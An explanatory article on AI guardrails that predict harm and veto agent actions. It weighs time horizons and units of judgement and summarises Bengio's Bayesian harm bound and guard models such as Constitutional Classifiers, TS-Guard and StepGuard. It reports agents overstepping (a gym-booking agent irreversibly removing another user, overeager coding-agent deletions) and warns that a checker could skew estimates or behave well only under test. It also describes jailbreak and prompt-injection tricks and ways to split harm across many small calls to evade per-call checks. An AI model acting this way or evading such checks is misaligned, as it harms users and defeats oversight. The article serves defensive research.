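# Time horizon and granularity of harm prediction for vetoing AI agents' actions

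## What a harm-predicting veto is asked to forecast

An AI agent is a system that pursues a given goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. One way to keep an agent from doing damage is to add a guardrail made up of a harm predictor and a rule. The harm predictor is a second model that estimates how likely a proposed action is to lead to a harm the designers named in advance. The rule blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

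An estimate of harm is ambiguous until someone specifies which piece of behaviour is being judged and over what period harm counts. A command that does no harm in the next second can still cause harm by the end of the week. Between 2024 and 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors published a series of proposals for guardrails of this kind. The proposals work out the mathematics of the veto in some detail but leave most of these choices to whoever builds the system.

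### The agent loop

Most current agents are language models running in a loop. The model receives the task and a record of everything so far as text. It replies with a tool call, which is a request to act outside its own text, such as by running a command. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the record. The model then reads the longer record and proposes its next tool call, and the loop repeats until the model stops. One run from task to stop is an episode, and the recorded steps are its trajectory.

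A guardrail acts between proposal and execution, before the proposed action has affected the outside world. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, separate the scaffold, which develops plans and proposes actions, from the harness, which controls the agent's tools, permissions and network connections. Before a consequential action runs, supervisory models and conventional software checks supply evidence about its likely consequences. The harness can then permit the action, add controls, request a revised plan, pass the decision to a human or trigger a safe fallback. Their example is an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The predictor estimates the separate probabilities that the patch will repair the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. None of these estimates specifies a time period, though a service interruption shows up within minutes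 and a new security hole can go unnoticed for a year.

Lu and Bengio cite a case from ABC News that shows why the check has to come before execution. An Australian user asked a personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking interface did not verify who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the waitlist. The user immediately asked it to reverse the action, but it could not.

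A more ordinary case is more useful for thinking about time. Suppose a small company asks an agent on Monday to free up space on a server. The agent lists the largest directories, finds forty gigabytes of old access logs, proposes a command to delete them, reports the recovered space after the command runs, and stops. That evening the server is running well and the user is satisfied. On Thursday an auditor asks for the deleted logs.

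### Why the predictor should have no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues against relying in the long run on the obvious choice of checker, another capable language model. Language models learn from text by people, who have goals and sometimes deceive, and developers then train them further by rewarding answers that evaluators like. This training could give a checker goals of its own. A checker with such goals could skew its harm estimates, for instance to pass a dangerous action that serves them.

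Their alternative is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. Its world model generates causal theories to explain the available observations, and gives more weight to those that fit the data and are short to state. Its inference machine takes a question and returns only the probability of an answer, averaged over those theories. It keeps no memory between questions. The authors think an AI needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world and goals of its own to be a dangerous agent. Scientist AI has the intelligence, but it has very little ability to act and gets no goals from its training.

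Most of the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) concerns how the predictor is trained. No training signal may reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers after deployment. The predictor may learn to forecast that an answer would cause a panic, for example, but it is not rewarded for causing or preventing the panic. The design also records most human text as "this source claimed X" and treats the truth of X as a separate question, so that the predictor explains what people say without copying it.

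*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's statement on the paper, presents the predictor as a way to block harmful actions by other AI systems. LawZero is the Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. According to the statement, the safety argument covers hidden goals inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that people build on top of it. In the server case, an honest mistake is the likely failure, because even a disinterested predictor can fail to foresee what happens on Thursday.

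Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the guardrail should catch actions that could plausibly cause harm in the short or long term, but they did not specify how far ahead it should forecast.

### The veto as a question with blanks

Written out in full, the quantity behind a veto looks like this:

P(H within k | c, do(a), continuation), compared with P(H within k | c, do(withhold a), continuation)

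H is the harm event, an outcome the designers specify. For the server, it might be "someone needs a record from this machine and cannot get it". If they chose "the server stops working" instead, deleting the logs would lower the risk. The context c is whatever the predictor can read, such as the command, the trajectory so far, and perhaps the company's mail. The action a is the unit being judged, which can be as small as a token (the word fragment a language model writes at each step) or as large as a whole episode. The notation do(a) means that the system makes the action happen, rather than merely learning that it happened.

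The horizon k is the length of the forecast, in steps or days. The continuation is what the agent, the guardrail and everyone else do afterwards. If a nightly backup runs before the deletion takes effect, the logs survive, so a forecast that reaches Thursday must include an assumption about backups. The second probability is the abstention baseline, the risk that remains if the action never runs.

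Two guardrails can both report a 2 per cent risk for the same command, but the figures can mean quite different things because the guardrails' designers defined the forecast differently.

### The Bayesian harm bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to trust an estimated probability of harm when nobody knows which account of the world is correct. Bengio explains the motivation in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, where he says that tests before deployment are spot checks and that an AI system may recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. A guardrail would evaluate the risk case by case while the system runs.

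In the 2024 paper, a theory is a full probabilistic account of how the world produces observations. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicted the data. The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which one. Averaging the members' harm estimates works badly if the right member is in an alarmed minority. Adopting the most alarmed member's estimate is always safe, but it lets a single far-fetched theory block every action. The compromise is to use the highest harm estimate among the members whose theories are still plausible.

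Suppose two theories remain in the server example (the numbers are invented). The first, with a weight of 94 per cent, is that nobody will want the logs this week. Under it, the chance of H after deletion is 0.5 per cent, because a disk can always fail. The second, with a weight of 6 per cent, is that an audit is due, which makes the chance 92 per cent. The weighted average is about 6 per cent, and the cautious estimate is 92 per cent. A guardrail that blocks at 10 per cent would allow the deletion if it used the average but block it if it used the cautious estimate.

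The paper proves two versions of the bound. The simpler one assumes that observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution (i.i.d. data). The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. Given enough data, that theory's harm estimate is at least as high as the true theory's, because the true theory then has the largest weight and a rival can only have a larger product by predicting more harm. The proposition guarantees that some amount of data is enough but doesn't specify how much.

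An agent's observations are not i.i.d., because what it sees depends on what it did before. The weight of the true theory therefore need not approach one, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its prior weight. The bound comes from ranking the theories from most to least plausible and keeping each one that holds at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. (The paper calls this fraction α, but the 2026 paper uses that letter for something else.) If κ is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the kept set throughout the run, so the highest harm estimate in the set is always at least as high as the true probability.

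The bound requires a small κ. If the true theory had a prior weight of 1 per cent and the designers accept a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails, κ must be below 0.0005. Any theory holding one two-thousandth of the total weight can then trigger a veto. If the designers instead set κ at 0.1 to let the agent do more work, the audit theory would drop out of the set, and the estimate for the deletion would fall from 92 per cent to 0.5 per cent. They also cannot know the true theory's prior weight.

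Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated gambling task, with 10,000 runs of at most 25 steps each. At each step the agent chose among ten options with unknown payoffs, and a payoff above a fixed limit caused an "explosion" that ended the run. With κ near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With κ near one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, where the agent could still do its job, the extra caution gave no clear advantage over plain averaging. The guardrail performed roughly the same, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. Each explosion also happened at the same step as the action that caused it, so the test doesn't measure how well the guardrail predicts delayed harm.

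### Where the 2024 paper puts the horizon

The definition itself is very open. The harm probability, Bengio and colleagues write, "can be any function of the theory", the context and the data. The context is a pair: the current state s and the action a under consideration. They then work through one way of computing it, for an agent that can observe the full state of its environment:

P(H | s, a, theory) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a, theory) × P(H | s′)

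(The paper also sums over the reward, which makes no difference here.) This formula averages the harm of the states that could come immediately after the action and includes no later states. For the server, the next state is a machine with forty gigabytes free and some files missing. Unless the designers count missing files as a harm in themselves, the sum is close to zero.

A designer can extend the same formula to a longer horizon by defining P(H | s′) as the probability that harm occurs at s′ or within a chosen number of steps after it. Unlike the one-step version, this definition requires specifying which actions follow s′.

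As far as I can tell from the proofs, the bound itself survives the change.

The i.i.d. proof needs only a harm probability that is a bounded function of the theory and the data, and the non-i.i.d. proof needs only the true theory to be in the kept set. Neither requires the harm to occur at the next step. Predicting harm further ahead probably causes more false alarms, because theories that agree about the next state of a server can disagree widely about the rest of the week, and the bound always uses the theory that gives the highest probability of harm.

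The paper ends with six open problems: limiting overcaution, computing the weights of theories efficiently, finding the cautious theory quickly, working with partial theories, turning natural-language specifications of harm into something with a probability, and correcting for the predictor's errors. None concerns harm that occurs after the next state. Bengio lists the same six in his summary.

### The 2026 rule: excess log-odds over abstaining

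The 2024 guardrail compares a probability of harm with a fixed ceiling, so it can block an action for a risk that was there anyway. The rule that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026 counts only what the action adds. It uses log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

Δ = log-odds of H if the system acts − log-odds of H if it abstains (or zero, if the difference is negative)

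The guardrail withholds the action when Δ is at least α, a threshold set by its designers. With α = 1, it blocks any action that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more, such as one that raises the probability from 1 to 2.7 per cent or from 50 to 73 per cent. The rule is therefore sensitive to small absolute increases in the probability of rare harms. To keep Δ finite, the guardrail clips probabilities very close to zero or one, so changes beyond those limits do not register.

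Strictly, the definition covers releasing an answer to a query, and abstaining means returning no prediction. The authors describe the guardrail as covering candidate actions in general, with the release of an answer as one case, so it extends naturally to tool calls. But they point out that the rule assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that an agent in the middle of a task may need some other safe default. For example, doing nothing is also risky if the server's disk is an hour from filling up and crashing the company's website.

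This rule specifies more of the forecast than the 2024 formula does. The baseline is abstention on this one query. The continuation keeps the deployment rule for all other queries the same, so the forecast assumes that later proposals will face the same guardrail. The unit is a single release. The whole trajectory has a separate limit, which the single-release rule does not guarantee by itself.

The definition still does not set a time horizon. H can be any event that the designers can state, so a designer who wants a time limit has to write it into the event, as in "by Friday, someone needs a record from this machine and cannot get it". The paper's examples of H are slow events, including an AI system escaping human oversight, a single actor accumulating resources, and a chatbot gradually damaging the mental health of many users over a long series of conversations. A forecast that stopped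 at the next state would be of little use against any of these.

### One deletion, several verdicts

The table applies the 2026 rule to the server, with α = 1 and invented probabilities. The one-week row uses the 6 per cent average from the two theories above. The one-year row assumes the company's clean-up script deletes logs after ninety days in any case.

| Horizon | Chance of H if the agent deletes | Chance of H if the guardrail withholds | Rise in log-odds | Verdict |
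|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0 | Allow |
| End of Monday's episode | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.2 | Allow |
| One week | 6% | 0.5% | 2.5 | Block |
| One year | 30% | 15% | 0.9 | Allow |

In the last row, the deletion adds fifteen percentage points of risk over a year, more than in any other row, yet the rule allows it. The baseline is also higher, because the script would have removed the logs by the summer anyway, and on the log-odds scale a rise from 15 to 30 per cent is smaller than a rise from 0.5 to 6 per cent. A rule based on the plain difference in probability would block the deletion in both of the last two rows. A longer horizon therefore does not always make this guardrail stricter, which is one reason the choice of horizon needs its own justification.

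The verdict also depends on the unit of judgement, even when the horizon is fixed at one week. A guardrail that judges token by token processes the start of a delete command before the directory name, so it cannot yet distinguish access logs from temporary files. One that judges tool calls evaluates the whole command and blocks it. But if the agent plans to copy the logs to an archive and then delete the originals, the plan as a whole is harmless, and a guardrail that evaluates the deletion without the copy would raise a false alarm.

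A veto that judges each call separately can also miss harm. The agent might delete the logs one file at a time over three hundred calls, each of which adds too little risk to reach α. Or it might change a setting so that the server keeps logs for seven days instead of ninety. That call deletes nothing itself, but the clean-up script deletes the older logs overnight. Judging the finished episode would catch the three hundred deletions, but only after the files are gone.

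Changing the unit or horizon of a forecast cannot make up for missing evidence. If the context includes an email announcing Thursday's audit, the audit theory gets nearly all the weight and the one-week estimate rises from 6 per cent towards 92. If the auditor only decides on Wednesday to come, Monday's 6 per cent may have been the best available estimate, even though the logs are still lost. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against what a reasoner could anticipate from the available data, and treat whether those data reveal the hazards that matter as a separate question.

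## What to judge: a token, a tool call, a plan or an episode

As in the server example, a guardrail that waits for more evidence can prevent less harm. Developers have built guards that judge tokens, tool calls, plans and whole episodes, mostly by training language models on labelled examples. The labels matter as much as the timing, because a guard learns to reproduce the verdicts its developers counted as correct. For the guards below, the labels are judgements of the behaviour itself, not records of whether harm later followed.

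### Tokens: forecasting the rest of a text

Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a check on the finished answer comes after the user has read most of it. *SentGuard* (2026) describes the choice of when to check as a scheduling problem. A guard that runs at every token can react soonest, but it needs one call per token and often has only a fragment to judge. A guard that runs once at the end can judge the whole response, but too late to stop it. SentGuard runs at the end of each sentence.

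Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, chose the token. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safety training should prevent. Their output classifier is a language model with an extra layer that produces a score at each token. Each training example is a complete output with a label y, which is 1 if the output as a whole is harmful. Training then compares the score at every token with that same label:

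loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over t from 1 to T of BCE(y, P(y = 1 | first t tokens))

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The next-token loss keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, and λ sets the weight of that loss. Suppose 30 per cent of the training outputs that open with a certain phrase turn out to be harmful. The penalty at that point is lowest if the classifier gives a score of 30 per cent. The score is therefore a forecast of harm up to the end of the response, based on how the training outputs usually continued.

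The system stops the output as soon as the score at any token passes a threshold. It cannot undo a stop, and Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier did better when trained on the highest score so far instead of the latest one. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on real traffic and 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The stopping mechanism also needed testing. The team traced one attack's apparent complete success to a bug that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

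Attackers then exploited the fact that the output classifier judged the answer without the question. They could, for example, tell the model to call its chemicals "food flavorings". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate check on prompts with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, or about half as many per query. Reading the extra context took about 50 per cent more compute. To reduce this, the team added a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute. The final system uses a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and flags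 0.05 per cent of production traffic.

The probe does less forecasting than the 2025 classifier. Cunningham and colleagues weighted its training towards the tokens most relevant to the verdict, so it can give a low score to the opening of a response that becomes harmful only later. They also averaged its scores over a window of tokens during training, because a single odd token could otherwise cause a whole answer to be flagged. *NExT-Guard* (2026) explains that the usual test counts a response as flagged if the guard fires at any point, so a long harmless answer gives any guard of this type thousands of chances to raise a false alarm.

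The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an open streaming guard model that labels each new token safe, unsafe or controversial. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) classes this as boundary detection, in which the guard looks for the point where harm begins. That paper instead trains a guard to forecast the risk of the whole response from its opening.

Token-level checks suit text because the harm is in the text. Stopping a weapons recipe a third of the way through prevents some of the harm, and a labeller can determine the correct verdict by reading the full answer. Stopping a tool call midway has almost no advantage over checking the complete call, because the software around an agent waits for the whole call before running it, so half a delete command does nothing.

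Even the full text of a call may not be enough to determine whether it is safe. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared pairs of agent trajectories in which every message and the final action were identical. The only difference was that one version left some information out of the tool's description, which made the call unsafe. Three open guard models ranked the unsafe version as riskier no more often than chance, though they were right more than 70 per cent of the time on pairs that differed in openly harmful content. A simple readout of the guards' internal states ordered up to 94 per cent of the tool pairs correctly. The guards' internal states therefore contained information about the difference, but their verdicts were based only on what the messages said.

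### Tool calls: the last moment before an effect

A step-level guard checks each tool call before it runs. It can read the user's request, the record so far, the proposed call and the tool descriptions. Earlier calls have already taken effect, but the guard can still block this one.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a test and a guard model for individual tool calls. They took agent trajectories from existing safety tests and labelled every call safe, controversial or unsafe, according to whether executing it would lead to potential risk. The definition gives no period in which the risk must appear. Some of the unsafe calls came from malicious users and others from prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The guard model, TS-Guard, writes a short analysis and then judges whether the user's request is harmful,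 whether the call follows a planted instruction, and whether the call is safe. In training, it loses a third of its reward for each wrong judgement.

Mou and colleagues report the results as F1, which combines the share of unsafe calls that a guard flags with the share of its flags that are right, and drops sharply if either is low. With controversial calls counted as unsafe, TS-Guard scored 90.2 on AgentHarm, a test built on harmful requests, and 94.8 on ASB and 86.2 on AgentDojo, which both test prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged every unsafe call in AgentDojo but scored only 56.6, because about six in ten of its alarms were false. A version of Qwen3Guard built for chat caught 1.7 per cent of the unsafe calls. They also noticed that many guards flag harmless calls too once a planted instruction appears in the record.

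A guard can block one call without ending the task. On AgentDojo, attacks against an unguarded GPT-4o agent succeeded 56 per cent of the time, and the agent completed 27 per cent of its legitimate tasks. When Mou and colleagues used TS-Guard to abort the task at the first alarm, attacks succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, but completion fell to 21 per cent. When they instead gave the agent TS-Guard's explanation and let it continue, attacks still succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, and completion rose to 43 per cent. On ASB, with a different agent, providing the full analysis rather than only the safety rating cut the attack success rate from 26 to 7 per cent.

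Mou and colleagues consider the delay from this feedback acceptable. Jiao and Anderson timed two other guards, similar in size to each other, on the same trajectories. The one that outputs a two-token label took 53 milliseconds, and the one that outputs about thirteen tokens took 215 milliseconds. A guard that writes an analysis first will take longer. That delay is tolerable once per tool call but would be intolerable once per token.

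### Error rates from a coding agent

Anthropic has published error rates for a check it runs on real users' agents. Claude Code, its coding agent, normally asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, so the company built a mode in which a classifier decides instead.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, which might contain persuasive excuses, and the results of earlier calls, which might contain planted instructions. A fast first pass outputs yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the call, a second pass reasons about the same text before deciding.

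| Check | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Real overeager actions missed (52 cases) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. The 17 per cent figure is the closest to ordinary use because it comes from real sessions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

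This check is mainly about permission and only partly about consequences. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier blocks this because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. For the same reasons, it would probably block the deletion of the access logs on Monday, without any forecast about an auditor on Thursday. But if the user had written "delete the old access logs", the agent would clearly have had permission, and only a forecast could have prevented the deletion.

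Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later trial that compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty requests. The classifier still allowed about one in nine of the commands, although the study had chosen them for being obviously dangerous.

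Developers also have to decide what counts as one action. An agent can write a harmful script in one call and run it in the next, and Anthropic doesn't check most file edits inside the project folder. Anthropic therefore instructs its classifier to judge a script's contents when the agent runs it, and to treat several commands joined in one line as a single action. A command that resets a code repository is destructive only if the user has unsaved work, which the call and the conversation may not show, so Anthropic now gives the classifier the state of the repository before such a command runs.

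### Plans: judging what the agent intends to do

A guard can also judge the agent's declared plan before the first call, when all harm is still preventable. One check then covers many steps. People may also read plans more carefully than single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to write the software, so the higher rate does not prove that they catch more danger.

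The main advantage of a plan is that it shows how the steps fit together. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, asked how a planning program could obey Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They distinguished two kinds of condition. For a condition C that is true at the start, with s_t as the state of the world after step t of T:

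dont-disturb(C): C is true in every state s_t

restore(C): C is true in the final state s_T

In their scheme, a dont-disturb condition overrides the agent's goal, so the agent must give up a task it can only finish by violating one. It may still finish a task if it cannot satisfy a restore condition.

Suppose C is "the access logs are in their usual folder". If C is a dont-disturb condition, the agent may not move the logs even for a minute, and a guard can enforce this by checking whether each call would break C. If C is a restore condition, the agent may move the logs to another disk, repair the first disk and move them back. To judge the first move, the guard needs the agent's plan or a forecast of its later actions, because the move alone doesn't show whether the agent will return the logs.

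Restore conditions also mean that a veto can cause harm, for example when a guard lets the agent move the logs away and then blocks the call that would bring them back. The harm also occurs if a time limit or a crash ends the episode before the logs are restored. Anyone who allows a temporary violation because the plan repairs it has to make sure that the repair can run.

A plan may also leave out something important. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care-home robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents and bring water if needed. A check before the robot moves can reject a plan that forgets the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on, but it cannot reveal that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. In Room 18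 the robot finds that rearranged furniture is blocking the delivery point, so the system has to make a new plan, which the old approval does not cover.

Nothing in the usual agent loop forces an agent to follow its plan, either. The plan is just text the model wrote earlier, and the next call can depart from it. Prompt injection makes this worse because the planted instruction often arrives in a tool result, after the guard has approved the plan.

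Skill at checking plans also seems to carry over poorly to checking individual tool calls. Safiron, a guard model built for complete plans, had F1 scores between 39.8 and 52.8 on the single-call tests that Mou and colleagues ran. A developer could not simply reuse it as a step-level guard, though these scores don't measure how well it judges plans.

### Episodes: judging the finished record

*AgentDoG* (2026) presents a guard that reads a complete trajectory. Its training data follows a taxonomy covering the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. A companion method traces an action back to the steps or sentences that triggered it. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) still judges the whole trajectory.

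A whole-trajectory judge has more evidence than any earlier check because its input includes every result, including whether the agent copied the logs before deleting them. But all the calls have already run, so the verdict can't block any of them. It can still be used to undo the damage, keep the agent from starting another episode or train a better guard. Even a whole trajectory can leave out later consequences, since Monday's ends three days before the auditor asks for the logs.

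The usual definition of a correct verdict loses part of the advantage of judging a whole trajectory. Jiao and Anderson follow the common rule that a trajectory is unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Taken literally, this rule labels three hundred small deletions safe if each one is safe alone, even though the judge can see them all. It also labels a trajectory unsafe when the agent makes a mistake and fully repairs it, so the label cannot express a restore condition.

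Judging with hindsight is also hard. Jiao and Anderson tested AgentDoG on six sets of labelled trajectories, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 for safe and unsafe cases. AgentDoG averaged 62.3, ranging from 43.3 to 92.7 across the sets. Their own method, which uses a language model's internal states, reached 86.2 after training on examples from all six. When they left each set out of training in turn, it averaged 65.7, against 61.1 for AgentDoG. Each set has its own safety policy, so much of the 86.2 probably comes from learning what each set counts as unsafe.

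### StepGuard: one model for calls and episodes

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge both proposed tool calls and finished trajectories. They generated the training examples automatically because real unsafe episodes are rare and expensive to label by hand.

The generator first picks a source of risk, a type of failure, a type of harm and a set of tools. It then plans a scenario with one unsafe action, called the anchor, and a simulator supplies the tool results to complete an unsafe trajectory. The generator keeps everything before the anchor and rewrites the rest in two safe ways. In one, the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other it recognises the risk and continues the task by a safer route. A fourth trajectory uses the same tools for a harmless task, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. Every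 action receives a safe or unsafe label with an explanation. Automatic rules check the format, and a language model checks whether the scenario is realistic and the anchor is correct.

These labels are useful because the safe and unsafe versions share the same history up to the anchor, so the guard can only tell them apart by the action itself. But the generator discards any plan that has no single unsafe anchor. The three hundred deletions could never appear in this data, because no single deletion is the unsafe action.

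Zheng and colleagues compared StepGuard with other models on three trajectory-level tests and two step-level tests. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Model | Trajectories | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (no guard training) | 63.3 | 69.2 |
| AgentDoG, built on Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| StepGuard, built on Qwen3-4B | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no guard training) | 53.2 | 69.4 |
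| TS-Guard, built on Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 83.3 |

AgentDoG's training raised its trajectory score by 14.5 points but lowered its step score by 8.1. False alarms caused the drop. In a separate breakdown, AgentDoG correctly classified 98.8 per cent of unsafe cases but only 26.5 per cent of safe ones. One likely reason is that a planted instruction anywhere in a finished record is decent evidence that something went wrong, whereas at a single step the agent may be ignoring it. Mou and colleagues noticed that guards flag harmless calls after an injection, which would fit this explanation. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the guards also differ in their training data.

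Training on steps, by contrast, did not make guards worse at judging trajectories. TS-Guard beat its untrained base model on both steps and trajectories, although it gained only about five points on trajectories. When Zheng and colleagues added labels for unfinished trajectories to StepGuard's data, its F1 on finished ones rose slightly, from 82.0 to 83.4. On this evidence, a developer who wants a guard that judges both steps and trajectories should start with step labels.

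StepGuard's headline scores for calls and episodes are close, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the two are equally easy to judge. The step score is an average of 93.0 on calls from AgentDojo and 75.2 on calls from AgentHarm. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model about a hundred times larger, had a step score of 84.4, slightly higher than StepGuard's.

After the first round of training, StepGuard was too cautious, judging 91.1 per cent of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3 per cent of safe ones. A second round gave more weight to whichever class the model was getting wrong more often, which changed these figures to 86.4 and 78.4 per cent. When the finished guard protected a live agent, attacks succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time on AgentDojo and 9.3 per cent on a harder test called AgentDyn. Averaged over both, successful attacks fell by 77.3 per cent and completion of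 legitimate tasks by 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell much further than on the other two tests, from 70.9 to 52.8 per cent. Zheng and colleagues list longer workflows among the settings they have not covered.

### The argument against a single layer

Each unit lacks something another has, which suggests that no single check could be enough. Bensalem and colleagues try to prove this. They define three sets of available information, each strictly containing the one before it. I_U contains the user's request, the policies and the roles, which are available before the agent observes anything. I_O adds the observed state of the world, and I_F adds what happens while the agent acts.

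The proof compares two runs with the same request and plan, one with Room 15 open and the other with it closed. A check that has only I_U receives identical input in both runs, so it must give the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. The same reasoning separates I_O from I_F, because two runs can start from the same observed state even though the robot hits somebody in only one of them. A system therefore needs at least three stages of checking, one for each set.

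That is correct about certainty, but a harm predictor doesn't need certainty. From I_U alone, it could estimate that a room is closed one day in twenty. Bensalem and colleagues correctly reply that such a number averages over possible worlds and guarantees nothing about the actual one, but a veto based on probability can still use it. An early forecast is vaguer than a late one but may be good enough to block a terrible plan.

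Bensalem and colleagues also accept a large exception to their result. A single component could meet all their requirements by rebuilding the three stages internally. A guard that runs before every call comes close to this, because each call's result is added to its input. They object that outsiders could not then measure each stage's error rate separately. This is a good reason to keep the stages visible to auditors, but it doesn't show that one predictor, consulted repeatedly, must fail. The argument does rule out a check that runs only once. The third stage also fits robots better than software. A robot arm can stop halfway through a movement, but there may be no chance to stop a delete command between its start and its effect.

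Layers of this kind cannot back each other up, because the plan check covers bad intentions and the check on the world covers closed rooms. In the paper's illustration, the three layers work with probabilities of 95, 90 and 92 per cent, which guarantees only a 77 per cent chance that all three succeed. The classifiers in Sharma and colleagues' system overlap much more, since a jailbreak that gets past the check on the prompt still has to get past the check on the answer.

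### Designs that combine units

One way to combine units is to let an early check set limits for later ones. In Bensalem and colleagues' design, the plan check passes on a maximum speed and a list of places to avoid, and the later layers enforce them. On the server, approval of a plan could come with a list of folders that the agent may delete. The check on each call would then only need to compare any deletion with that list, even if the agent changed its plan.

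Claude Code already judges more than one unit. A separate detector scans tool results for planted instructions, and the classifier judges each call. Claude Code also applies a rule to the whole episode, returning control to the user if the classifier blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session. When the agent hands work to a second agent, the classifier checks the assignment first and reviews the second agent's whole history at the end. The first check can refuse the assignment, but the final review only adds a warning to the results because the work is already done.

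*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checks each tool call and also keeps track of earlier ones. A set of rules and an optional language model give every action one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or send for review. A session tracker compares the sequence so far with seven known patterns of attack. In one, an agent reads a file of passwords, encodes it and sends it to an outside address. Each step can look harmless on its own, but the tracker raises the risk level when the steps occur in that order. The rules typically run in a few milliseconds. The system gave the right verdict in 95.0 per cent of Yang's own 300 scenarios and 96.7 per cent of another 630, though Yang had patched the rules before the final run on the second set.

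The tracker can stop the last step of a sequence before the data leaves, which a judge of finished episodes cannot do. But it only recognises patterns written down in advance, and it rates risk from "none" to "critical" without giving probabilities. Stopping an agent that takes an unlisted route, or that does a little damage many times, requires a guard that keeps a running total.

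## How small risks per step add up over an episode

A guardrail that keeps a running total of risk needs a rule for combining the risks of individual steps. Suppose each step of a 500-step episode carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of harm. The chance that all 500 steps pass without harm is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent, so the episode carries a risk of about 39 per cent. To keep the risk of the whole episode to 1 per cent, the guardrail would have to limit the risk of each step to about 0.002 per cent.

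Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, make the same calculation for an agent that does a series of tasks without supervision. If its guard is 95 per cent effective on each task, the chance of at least one failure exceeds 50 per cent after fourteen tasks. They add that this result depends heavily on the failures being independent. Real failures often share a cause, such as a misreading of the user's request.

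The union bound removes the assumption:

P(harm at any step) ≤ P(harm at step 1) + … + P(harm at step n)

If each of 500 steps has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of harm over the whole episode is at most 50 per cent. It reaches that ceiling if no episode contains more than one harmful step, and could be as low as 0.1 per cent if the harmful steps all occur in the same episodes. When the total is small, the ceiling is close to the figure calculated by assuming the steps are independent. For 500 steps at 0.002 per cent, both are about 1 per cent.

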